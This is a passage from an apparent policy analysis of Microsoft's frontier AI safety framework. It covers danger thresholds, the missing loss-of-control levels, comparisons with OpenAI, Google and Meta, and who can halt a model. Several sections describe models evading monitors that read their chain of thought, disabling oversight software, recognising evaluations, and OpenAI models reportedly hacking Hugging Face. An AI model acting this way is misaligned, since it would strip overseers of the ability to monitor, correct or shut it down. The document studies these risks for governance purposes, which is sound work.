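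At the 20% utilisation of the earlier model, this comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new run's utilisation may have differed, but any value from 8% to 76% gives a result between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. MAI-Base-2 is therefore almost certainly above the EU's threshold and very probably below the American ones. The compute condition in the 2025 version of the framework would not have covered it, although a team that calls its work "frontier pre-training" would have had trouble denying the intent. Under the 2026 version, the model should be in scope through the EU AI Act if Microsoft brings it to the European market. In that case, Microsoft should already have screened it during and after pre-training. The framework sets no deadline for publishing the results.

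MAI-Base-2 also illustrates why compute is an unreliable guide to ability. 凤凰网, relaying a Business Insider report, quotes Suleyman as telling staff that the model outperforms the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute. If so, OpenAI used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, and two models of about equal ability are very different distances from the American thresholds. Suleyman has an obvious interest in this comparison. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a month later he more modestly placed Microsoft's model "in the same ballpark" as OpenAI's.

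The later comparison used log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. According to Faisal, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers report this number and agree on limits they would not cross until safety monitoring caught up. As an entry condition for Microsoft's screen, log-perplexity would have the advantage of measuring what a model has learned instead of the resources used to train it, and Microsoft could track it during pre-training. It would miss what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so it could not replace the check after post-training.

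Small specialised models are a harder case for the framework. On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which it offers for defending software. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Finding weaknesses to repair them takes much the same skill as finding them to attack. The low cost suggests a fairly small model, although price is only a rough sign of training compute. If the model is below the legal thresholds and is not a heavily fine-tuned version of another model, the 2026 framework does not require a screen.

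The 2025 version might have covered the model if Microsoft had counted such a result as a jump in software engineering. Even then, testing the six general abilities would have been an indirect way to examine a model built for cybersecurity. Microsoft already uses a cybersecurity benchmark to advertise the model, which weakens its reason for putting off direct tests of dangerous abilities.

The February 2026 framework appears to be the latest version. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six, so the next discussion is due by February 2027. In September 2026, it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for MAI models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The code is a separate document and does not change which models the framework screens.

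## Are the framework's danger thresholds fit for an AGI project?

The thresholds in Microsoft's framework are reasonable for weapons and hacking but work badly for autonomy. Microsoft has set no threshold for loss of control, arguably the greatest danger in an AGI project.

### The levels Microsoft set in 2025

Microsoft has published its own safety thresholds since February 2025, eight months before its contract with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI. It had long relied on OpenAI's models, and the two companies shared thresholds on their joint Deployment Safety Board. The first version of Microsoft's framework already covered three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy. Each has four levels, from low to critical.

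The 2026 revision seems to have left the levels unchanged. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, quotes the CBRN levels from the 2025 version, and they match the current ones word for word. Microsoft's change log lists no changes to the levels for the other two dangers.

The table paraphrases the two upper levels. A model that reaches either one needs further review and safeguards before deployment.

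| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new weapon, or gives someone with moderate skills, such as a science degree, meaningful help with a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Gives people with low to medium skills meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding flaws nobody knew about | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables well-resourced experts to attack well-defended targets in new ways |
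| Advanced autonomy | Does several days' worth of varied human work alone and recovers from complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost, and greatly speeds it up |

The weapons levels depend on who gets help and what they can make with it. This is sensible because far more people have a science degree than a doctorate in virology, so helping the larger group creates more potential attackers. The cyber levels are less distinct because low-skilled people appear in both columns. A model that helped a beginner attack a power grid through a major flaw would fit both descriptions.

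### How a model gets its rating

Models that show "frontier capabilities" in the framework's first screen get a deeper capability assessment. Testers attack the model and measure its abilities systematically, looking for signs of a high or critical level. Microsoft has them record their assumptions, method and any doubts about whether the method is valid.

Outside specialists help evaluate a model when Microsoft thinks the model's risks call for it. Some test the model themselves through an API, and others only review Microsoft's tests. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders. Microsoft promises to disclose the extent of the outsiders' involvement "where applicable".

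The result of any such test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model might fail a hacking task when it has one attempt and no tools, then succeed with a web browser, a code editor and fifty attempts. Testers therefore use techniques to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, give it tools, improve their prompts or have several copies work together.

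Microsoft says testers should extrapolate to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. This standard is good but hard to meet, since a government could spend much more on an attack than Microsoft spends on a test. OpenAI handles the same problem by treating the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Microsoft gives each model a pre-mitigation score (a rating before safeguards) for each danger. It bases the score on what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which can consider conditions outside the model as well as test results. These conditions include safeguards that a product might add and institutions that might limit the harm. It is odd to consider a product's safeguards in a score meant to exclude them. Microsoft could count the same filter twice, once to keep the initial score down and again to show that the remaining risk is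 low.

The holistic assessment also covers how much a model adds to tools people already have, including models anyone can download. This comparison is reasonable for any single model.

But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a novice has almost no chance of making a certain toxin, and each new model on the market raises that chance by two percentage points over the best earlier one. After ten releases the chance is about 20%, although no single model added more than two points. Microsoft could rate every one of its own models low or medium.

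OpenAI avoids this in the biological and chemical tier that covers help to novices, where it compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a baseline without generative AI, so a model's rating does not fall just because another company has released something similar. Google does consider competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

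### The rule that safeguards must lower the rating

If a model scores low or medium on every danger, Microsoft can deploy it under its ordinary AI policies. If the model scores high or critical on any danger, Microsoft has to add safeguards and evaluate it again until its capabilities "are rated low or medium". If the safeguards are not good enough, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment until better ones exist.

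This works fairly well for weapons, because the low CBRN level includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about such attacks. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus can therefore move from high to low by refusing to do so, and ordinary customers lose very little. Making the refusals reliable is difficult, as the jailbreak tests of MAI-Thinking-1 showed.

The rule makes much less sense for autonomy. The autonomy levels are defined by how much useful work a model can do without help, not by harm, so there is no dangerous request for the model to refuse. A model at the high level could be a very good software engineer, which is what AI developers are trying to build and sell.

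Suppose Microsoft trains a coding agent that can do three days of an engineer's work on its own. Microsoft could limit it to jobs that would take a person a few hours to bring its rating down to medium. But customers could then get much the same service from a weaker and cheaper model.

Microsoft could also make the agent wait for a person to approve each major step, but this would not reduce its capability to the medium level. That level describes a model that needs human help with complex errors, whereas this agent would stop only because Microsoft had set it to. A customer who approved every step without reading would still have a product with high-level capability.

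Monitoring the agent and confining it to an isolated computer (a sandbox) would be better safeguards, because they could catch or contain harmful actions without making the agent much less useful. But the agent could still do three days' work, so on a literal reading of the framework its autonomy rating would stay high and Microsoft could not release it.

Microsoft leaves room for a looser reading, because in one place it writes that the model's "risk level", not its capability, should be low or medium after safeguards. Monitoring could then count toward meeting that requirement. This reading is more sensible, and Microsoft would probably adopt it for a product it wanted to sell. But the autonomy levels measure hours of work instead of risk, so they would no longer help anyone decide when the safeguards were good enough.

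Other developers have avoided this problem. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly requires safeguards to bring a high-risk model down to the risk of a "moderate or lower" one. But Meta rates a model by how much it could contribute to specific catastrophes, so a safeguard that blocks the catastrophe lowers the rating even if the model remains just as capable. OpenAI and Google require only that the remaining risk be acceptable, whatever the model can do.

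#### Have leading models reached the high level?

The best coding models were probably at or near Microsoft's high level for autonomy by late 2026. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September. That sounds like the "vast majority of coding tasks", but Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results, so it isn't clear that Claude did it "autonomously". Careful reviewers could choose different levels based on the same evidence.

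MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's own flagship model in June 2026, was probably below the framework's high level. Microsoft AI reported that it failed almost half of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. These tasks are harder than everyday coding, but a model that fails so many of them is unlikely to match experts on nearly everything.

Microsoft's larger models may soon reach the framework's high level for autonomy, and Microsoft plainly wants them to. If its superintelligence team succeeds, its models will reach that level and later the critical one. Read literally, the framework would then require Microsoft to hold back the product it created the team to build. I think Microsoft would be more likely to reinterpret the rule than follow it, and it would be better to fix the wording before that happens.

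#### Security

Microsoft must also tighten security around a model that scores high, and this part of the framework works as well for autonomy as for weapons. Microsoft has to encrypt the model's weights, restrict access to them and test its defenses with a simulated theft. These measures are meant to stop most cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders.

Microsoft promises its strongest protection for critical models but concedes that security practices need "further work and investment". It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

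Security against theft matters most at the critical level for autonomy, because a thief could use the stolen model to build better ones. Google makes the same argument for its own models. It recommends the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND for a model that can fully automate its research teams, but warns that the whole industry needs to do the same. Microsoft also refers to RAND's levels as a benchmark, but it doesn't specify which one a critical model needs.

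### The missing levels

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example by deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and at scale.

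Microsoft set no levels for either. In the appendix where the levels should be, it says only that it is studying methods and researching how to evaluate models and set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". The two entries are almost identical. For manipulation, Microsoft adds that customers may not use its AI services to misinform or manipulate people, but this rule does not limit how manipulative a model can be when Microsoft releases it.

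Microsoft promises to score each model from low to critical on every tracked danger, using the levels in the appendix, but testers can't do that for a danger without levels. If a model can't score high on loss of control, its score can't trigger more safeguards. Microsoft's promise to pause when it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" would still apply, but nobody has defined how much risk of losing control is too much.

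Microsoft's autonomy levels are a poor substitute because they measure what a model can do, not how it behaves. A model that can do a week of engineering work and always stops when told to would get a high rating, while a model that can do only a few hours of work but disables the software that monitors it would get a medium one.

Microsoft AI wants its models to remain "subordinate technologies under human control", so it should have a stronger reason than most companies to define what loss of control would look like.

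In Microsoft's defence, the science is immature, and it's more honest to admit that a method is missing than to invent a number. Naming loss of control as a danger is also an improvement on the 2025 version, which did not track it. But Microsoft has since announced a reasoning model and a much larger base model, and it has published no levels for loss of control.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

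OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published something more specific on loss of control. OpenAI sets three tiers for it in its own *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google added a single level for loss of control in April 2026. Meta starts from the ways people could lose control and works backwards to the abilities a model would need.

| Developer | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Harmful manipulation |
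|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No levels | Critical autonomy: full automation at a fraction of the human cost | No levels |
| OpenAI | Three tiers, largely exploratory | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No tiers |
| Google | One level, for models that might significantly undermine human control | Two levels, for faster AI progress and for full automation of a research team | One exploratory level |
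| Meta | Two outcomes: people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor it in use | Part of the first outcome, when development outpaces evaluation | Large-scale fraud and scams, under cybersecurity |

#### Loss of control

At OpenAI's lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. At the second, it does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably escape detection, even when a monitor reads its chain of thought. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably establish whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

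The upper tiers are hard to test because a model that can reliably evade detection might also evade the test for that ability. A reassuring result could mean either that the model is harmless or that it evaded the test. If testers need direct proof that a model has reached the second tier, they may never get it.

Google's wording deals with this better because it puts the burden of proof on the company instead of on its critics. Its level concerns situational awareness (how well a model understands the setting it runs in) and stealth (how well it can get around basic oversight). A model reaches the level when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it might significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use. It may accept the model if it finds the model very unlikely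 to have the tendencies needed to undermine control, or if safeguards such as monitoring reduce the risk enough.

Meta argues that many routes to losing control involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it makes sense to watch those mechanisms instead of trying to predict every disaster. In one of its scenarios, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. In others, the model disables its monitors, or learns what they look for and adapts. Meta can test for the abilities behind these scenarios, such as recognising an evaluation, before anything goes wrong.

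None of these thresholds is precise. OpenAI doesn't define "reliably", Google doesn't define "significantly", and Meta judges whether a model "could substantially contribute" to a scenario. But their testers at least know what to look for. Microsoft could borrow from all three without waiting for the science to mature.

#### Automated AI research

Microsoft has a threshold for automated AI research at the critical level of autonomy, but it is far above the high level. A model reaches the high level if it can do several days' work or most expert coding, but reaches the critical level only if it can automate the whole research pipeline. A model that doubled the speed of research while people still ran the laboratory would still be rated high, even though the company would have half as much time to test each new generation.

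OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is the most precise of the four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as requiring a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If one generation took ten months in 2024, a model would reach the threshold by helping OpenAI make the same progress every two months for several months.

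Google has an intermediate level for AI that has made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past. An earlier version of its framework gave twice the historical rate as an example, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google dropped the figure in version 3.0. Google's higher level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

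In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That doubling is well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, but it would be a strong candidate for Google's lower level, especially with the old example. At Microsoft, it would make a model critical only if the model had also automated the whole pipeline.

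The timing of safeguards also matters, because a model that automates AI research does so inside the company, perhaps long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its top level, Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google reviews high-risk internal uses, and Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. Microsoft requires safeguards for high and critical models "prior to deployment" but doesn't make clear whether internal use counts as deployment.

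*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted in May 2026, objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards that its Critical level requires. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The lack of outside testing seems more serious to me, because outsiders can dispute a threshold's wording but can't check a result that only the company has seen.

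#### Harmful manipulation

Microsoft's lack of tiers for manipulation is less unusual, since OpenAI has none either. OpenAI argues that companies can deal with influence campaigns better by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release. This is plausible for election propaganda, which needs many accounts and leaves traces, but less convincing for a chatbot that gradually changes the beliefs of one lonely user.

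Google has set one exploratory level, for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The level applies only if these changes could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google says it may change this level substantially as research develops.

### How OpenAI applied its cyber threshold

OpenAI has already had to apply, under pressure, a threshold defined in words. In July 2026, after its models hacked the startup Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Another person in the article suggested the level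 might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

Both views are consistent with the framework's wording. A model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and one successful attack does not show that a model can exploit flaws of every severity.

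A few weeks later OpenAI made a clearer decision about a different model, the then unreleased Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

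OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the danger threshold. Microsoft's framework has no similar rule for inconclusive tests, so Microsoft's testers could in good faith give a model the lower rating when its results are uncertain.

As written, however, Microsoft's critical cyber level is stricter than OpenAI's. A model reaches it by enabling well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new ways, while OpenAI's level requires the model to do the work itself. If OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical level, Microsoft's reviewers would have had even more trouble ruling out theirs. The weakness in Microsoft's framework is that moving from a high to a critical rating strengthens only the security measures. Its appendix otherwise lists the same requirement for both, "further review and mitigations".

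### How outside reviewers rated the framework

Two comparisons from 2025 gave rather different impressions of Microsoft's framework because they measured different things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checked the policies of twelve companies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, elicitation and conditions for halting development. Microsoft's policy had all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. But METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a weak threshold counted the same as a strict one.

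Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the same twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment in three of the four areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The scores are based only on the published frameworks, not on other documents such as reports on individual models.

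| Area | Microsoft | Median of the twelve | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 54% |

Microsoft's overall score equals the median, and the best company, Anthropic, reached only 34%. The last column combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, so Microsoft could triple its score by copying what its competitors already do. The researchers don't expect any framework to score near 100%, because the older industries had decades to develop their methods.

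Stelling and colleagues praise Microsoft for linking elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and its score for commitment to internal audits was the highest of the twelve companies. They criticise it for being vague about when it would pause development and for having no process for showing that a capable model is safe. Eight of the companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and the researchers single out "meaningful uplift", a phrase used throughout Microsoft's risk levels for weapons, as too vague.

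Both comparisons almost certainly assessed the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework. METR's dates from December 2025 and lists only the three original dangers. Stelling and colleagues finished theirs before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, the same month Microsoft revised its framework. They also fault Microsoft for showing no sign of risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could turn into harm. Microsoft describes its risk modelling in the 2026 version, along with open-ended testing to find new dangers.

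The current version would therefore probably score better at identifying risks. But even if Microsoft matched the combined best practices in that area and went from 7% to 47%, its overall score would rise by only ten percentage points, to 28%, because the four areas count equally. It would still be behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

These scores shouldn't carry too much weight. The researchers assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it, and they acknowledge that grading involves judgment. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, though the researchers disclose this. But their work does show that other companies were already doing better than Microsoft in 2025, which answers the possible defence that nobody could reasonably set better thresholds yet.

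### Microsoft's case for flexible thresholds

Microsoft deliberately defined its thresholds in words, arguing that this offers "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* makes the related point that "model capability alone will not determine the impact of AI", which also depends on the organisations that build and use it.

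This argument has some merit. Benchmarks date quickly, as the framework's first screen has already shown, and a threshold of 80% on a particular test could be meaningless within a year. Developers can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. A description such as "helps a novice make a known weapon" stays relevant for longer because it refers to the harm to be prevented.

But flexible wording also lets a company decide what its threshold means after it has seen the results. Suppose Microsoft asks 200 people with science degrees to attempt a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon, and half of them have the model's help. Ten succeed without it and fifteen with it. The success rate is five percentage points higher with the model, a 50% increase, but the difference could be partly luck. Microsoft's text gives no way to tell whether this is "meaningful uplift", and the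 people who decide will know how much a high rating would cost the company.

Numeric thresholds don't entirely prevent a company from relaxing its standards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. But outsiders noticed because they had a number to compare. If xAI had written "meaningful uplift" from the beginning, it could have relaxed its standard without changing the text.

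Microsoft could keep its descriptions and still make them testable, for example by deciding in advance which test scores would point to a higher tier, as OpenAI does. The EU's code of practice also calls for risk tiers that are "measurable". Microsoft's levels for autonomy come closest to this, because they refer to less than an hour, a few hours or several days of human work. But Microsoft's rule on safeguards makes less sense for autonomy than for any other danger.

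The argument from impact is weaker for an AGI project than for an ordinary product. The harm a chatbot does depends greatly on who uses it and for what, so it is reasonable to look beyond the model. But a model that deceives its developers could do harm inside Microsoft's laboratory before it has any customers.

Flexibility also can't justify having no levels for loss of control, because a company can publish a provisional level and change it later, as Google did. Its 2025 framework had two exploratory levels for a model's ability to reason its way around human control, and in April 2026 Google replaced them with the level for stealth and situational awareness.

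## Who at Microsoft can stop a model?

Senior executives responsible for AI governance, or people they delegate to, can refuse to release one of Microsoft's frontier models. Microsoft does not name these executives in its framework. It also does not say who could stop a model during training or while only its own staff are using it.

### From test results to a release decision

A model reaches the executives after a deeper capability assessment. Microsoft's staff write up its ratings before and after safeguards and attach a recommendation to release it. Under Microsoft's framework, that recommendation has to argue that:

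- safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh the risk that remains
- the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release

"Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" then make the final decision. They must also judge whether the staff tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do and to reduce its risks.

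The process is stronger because a recommendation has to make all three claims. A model that sped up drug research but carried a high risk of helping someone build a weapon would fail on the first claim, however great its benefits. But Microsoft does not define whose benefits count. In a March 2026 staff memo, published in Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Suleyman wrote that in-house models would bring the cost savings Microsoft needs to run AI at an immense scale. Microsoft would keep those savings, while a cyberattack would mostly harm people outside the company.

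The procedure also leans towards release. Staff send the executives a case for deploying the model, and the framework describes no equivalent document arguing against it. Testers must record any concerns about their methods, so some doubts should reach the executives. But if one tester thought a model deserved a high rating and colleagues settled on medium, nobody would have to tell the executives about the disagreement.

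Most Microsoft releases don't go through this procedure, because it applies only to models that needed a deeper assessment. MAI-Thinking-1 probably didn't go through it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), selected customers tried the model in a private preview before the public preview in August. Microsoft's general AI governance programme received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day. In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not say how many cases it refused or delayed, so outsiders can't tell how often its reviewers stop anything.

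### Who holds these roles?

The Executive Officers are most likely Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. They jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the governance programme. Microsoft does not link the council to the release decision, so naming them is an inference from their roles. Smith was still in his post in late September 2026, when Microsoft also put its communications staff under him (Bishop 2026, *Internal memos*). If Smith approves models, he would also oversee how Microsoft explains any harm they cause.

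The council's oversight meetings are quarterly, which is not often enough to approve every model. Microsoft announced seven models in June 2026 and released another seven in November. So delegates probably make many of the decisions under the framework. Microsoft does not specify how senior they must be or which part of the company they come from.

The framework requires Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, to review changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them, but it does not give her a vote on individual models.

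The people who build the models are in a different part of the company. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI and reports to Nadella. In March 2026, Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence. About a week later, Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* reported that Ali Farhadi, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was joining as a corporate vice president under Suleyman. By August, Farhadi led the Superintelligence team, which builds most of Microsoft's own frontier models.

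The March reorganisation created a modest check, because Andreou does not build the models and can more easily reject a model that isn't good enough for Copilot. But Andreou has a secondary reporting line to Suleyman, who also sits on Copilot's leadership team. A product chief is more likely to notice that a model is slow or expensive than that it could help someone attack a power grid.

Smith, Scott and Suleyman all answer to Nadella. If the governance executives refused to release a model and Suleyman objected, Nadella would presumably have to decide. He told staff in March that progress on models was "more critical than ever to our success as a company".

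Nadella in turn answers to the board. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The framework mentions board oversight but does not require the board to approve a model, or even to be told about a disputed one, before release. It also subjects the whole process to independent internal audit. Auditors can find out whether staff skipped a test or a signature, but they usually check afterward and are not experts on dangerous models.

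Employees can raise concerns about the framework through internal channels, anonymously if they prefer, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. Over the past year it also updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. These channels could be important because the staff who test a model will often be the first to know that something is wrong. But a complaint does not automatically delay a release, and investigating it may take longer than the launch schedule allows.

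### Could a model's developer also approve it?

Microsoft's framework requires only the internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators to be independent of the model's developers. On a literal reading, everyone else involved could work for Suleyman, including the testers and the people who write the recommendation.

Suleyman probably would not sign the approval himself, because he does not run the AI governance programme. He might still be an "executive officer" under US securities law, which includes the head of a company's main division in that term. The text also leaves a loophole, because it does not prevent the Executive Officers from delegating a decision to Suleyman or Farhadi, or to someone whose bonus depends on the launch. The Responsible AI Council may also include someone from the model-building side, since its members are corporate vice presidents from every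 area of the business. Farhadi has that rank, but Microsoft's description of the council doesn't list its members.

Microsoft's practice seems better than its written policy. The AI Red Team, which is separate from the model teams, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Over the past year Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological and cyber weapons. These testers make it harder for a model team to hide a problem, but they only supply evidence. Microsoft (2023) also promised to bring in independent experts for its own highly capable models and to give summaries of their findings to "key stakeholders", but these experts too only supply evidence.

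### Stopping training and internal use

The Executive Officers' decision covers deployment. A model can become dangerous earlier, for example if it learns during training to get around the software that monitors it. The table shows who decides at each stage under the framework.

| Stage | What could lead to a stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A screen shows signs of a significant jump in capability | Not named |
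| Internal use | Unclear, because Microsoft does not say whether this counts as deployment | Unclear |
| Release | The case for any of the three claims is too weak | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Any stage | A risk that Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Not named |

The last row contains Microsoft's most important promise. If the company finds such a risk, it says, "we will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. Microsoft does not say who "we" refers to. Suleyman could stop a training run because he is in charge of it. It is much less clear who could stop one against his wishes. Nadella could, as his superior, and the board could instruct Nadella to do so. Smith, Scott and Crampton could try to persuade Nadella, but the framework does not explicitly let any of them halt training.

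The evidence needed for a pause is just as vague. Suppose a model's score on a hard coding test jumps from 50% to 75% halfway through pre-training. The framework allows Microsoft to pause and review the model then, but commits it to pausing only when it can't reduce a risk enough. The model's developers could argue that nobody has tried to reduce the risk yet, since they add most safeguards after pre-training, and they could repeat this at every screen until the model was nearly finished. For loss of control, Microsoft has set no levels, so reviewers would not even have an agreed description of the danger.

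A short pause would not cost Microsoft much money. MAI-Base-2, its largest known model, trained on 16,000 chips. Leaving them idle for a week would waste about 2.7 million chip-hours, or roughly $11 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. The chips could do other work in the meantime, and developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can resume where they stopped. The delay matters more than the money, because Microsoft is trying to catch up with its competitors, and a pause of several months could leave it with a model that nobody wants to buy.

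Microsoft is not publicly known to have paused a model under this promise. That may be because it had trained few large models before MAI-Base-2. Microsoft also doesn't promise to announce a pause, so a halt to an unreleased model could remain secret. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed that it had paused some internal work with Astra in August.

### Humanist superintelligence and the promise to stop

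Suleyman and Nadella have made broader promises than those in the framework. When Suleyman announced Microsoft's plan for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, he told Axios that the project had to produce an AI "subservient to humans". Nadella also said in September 2026 that superintelligence must stay under human control, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026).

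Suleyman still favors fast progress. In the same interview, he told Axios, "We are accelerationists." He confirmed that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and thought it should. But he conceded that it was difficult to decide when and how to let AI systems learn on their own. The laboratory would make these decisions long before the Executive Officers received a recommendation, and Suleyman is responsible for both advancing its research and restraining it.

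He made his clearest promise in another Axios interview a year later. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying, "if we can't align it we should not build it", and adding that "we should stop entirely". He runs Microsoft's training, and this commitment would cover loss of control even without levels for it in the framework.

But the rule is hard to apply. Suleyman has met nobody with a reassuring answer on safety, so the rule, taken literally, would stop work on superintelligence today. He presumably means something weaker, such as stopping when tests show that people can't reliably control a model. Developers can run those tests only after building some version of the model, so someone has to apply the rule during training, and the framework names no one to do that. The rule is also Suleyman's own promise, not company policy, so his successor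 could abandon it without changing any document.

### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft on 14 September 2026, sets rules for how MAI models behave. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyberoperations, or produce violent or sexually explicit content. They must also not try to evade human oversight. An agent that switched off its monitoring software to finish a harmless job faster would still break that rule.

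The code also contains a chain of command, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief*, a Fortune interview with Suleyman. AI developers generally use the term for the order of priority among conflicting instructions, for example when a user asks for something the company running the service has prohibited.

The draft code sets a chain of command for models, not for Microsoft's executives, and nothing reported about it gives a person or committee the power to stop a model that breaks the rules. The code could still help whoever has that power. If Microsoft trained a model to follow it and the model kept evading oversight in tests, the developers would have failed by their own standard and would find it harder to argue for release. Microsoft would have to decide in advance how many failures are too many, because no large model follows its rules every time.

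Microsoft was not yet using the code to train its models when it opened the consultation. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it from 2027, so MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Base-2 both predate the revision. The result of the consultation is still unclear. The most important addition to look for in the revised code is consequences for breaking it. Public comments may well have improved the rules for models, but a consultation on model behaviour was not an obvious place to ask who should be able to overrule Suleyman.

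### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

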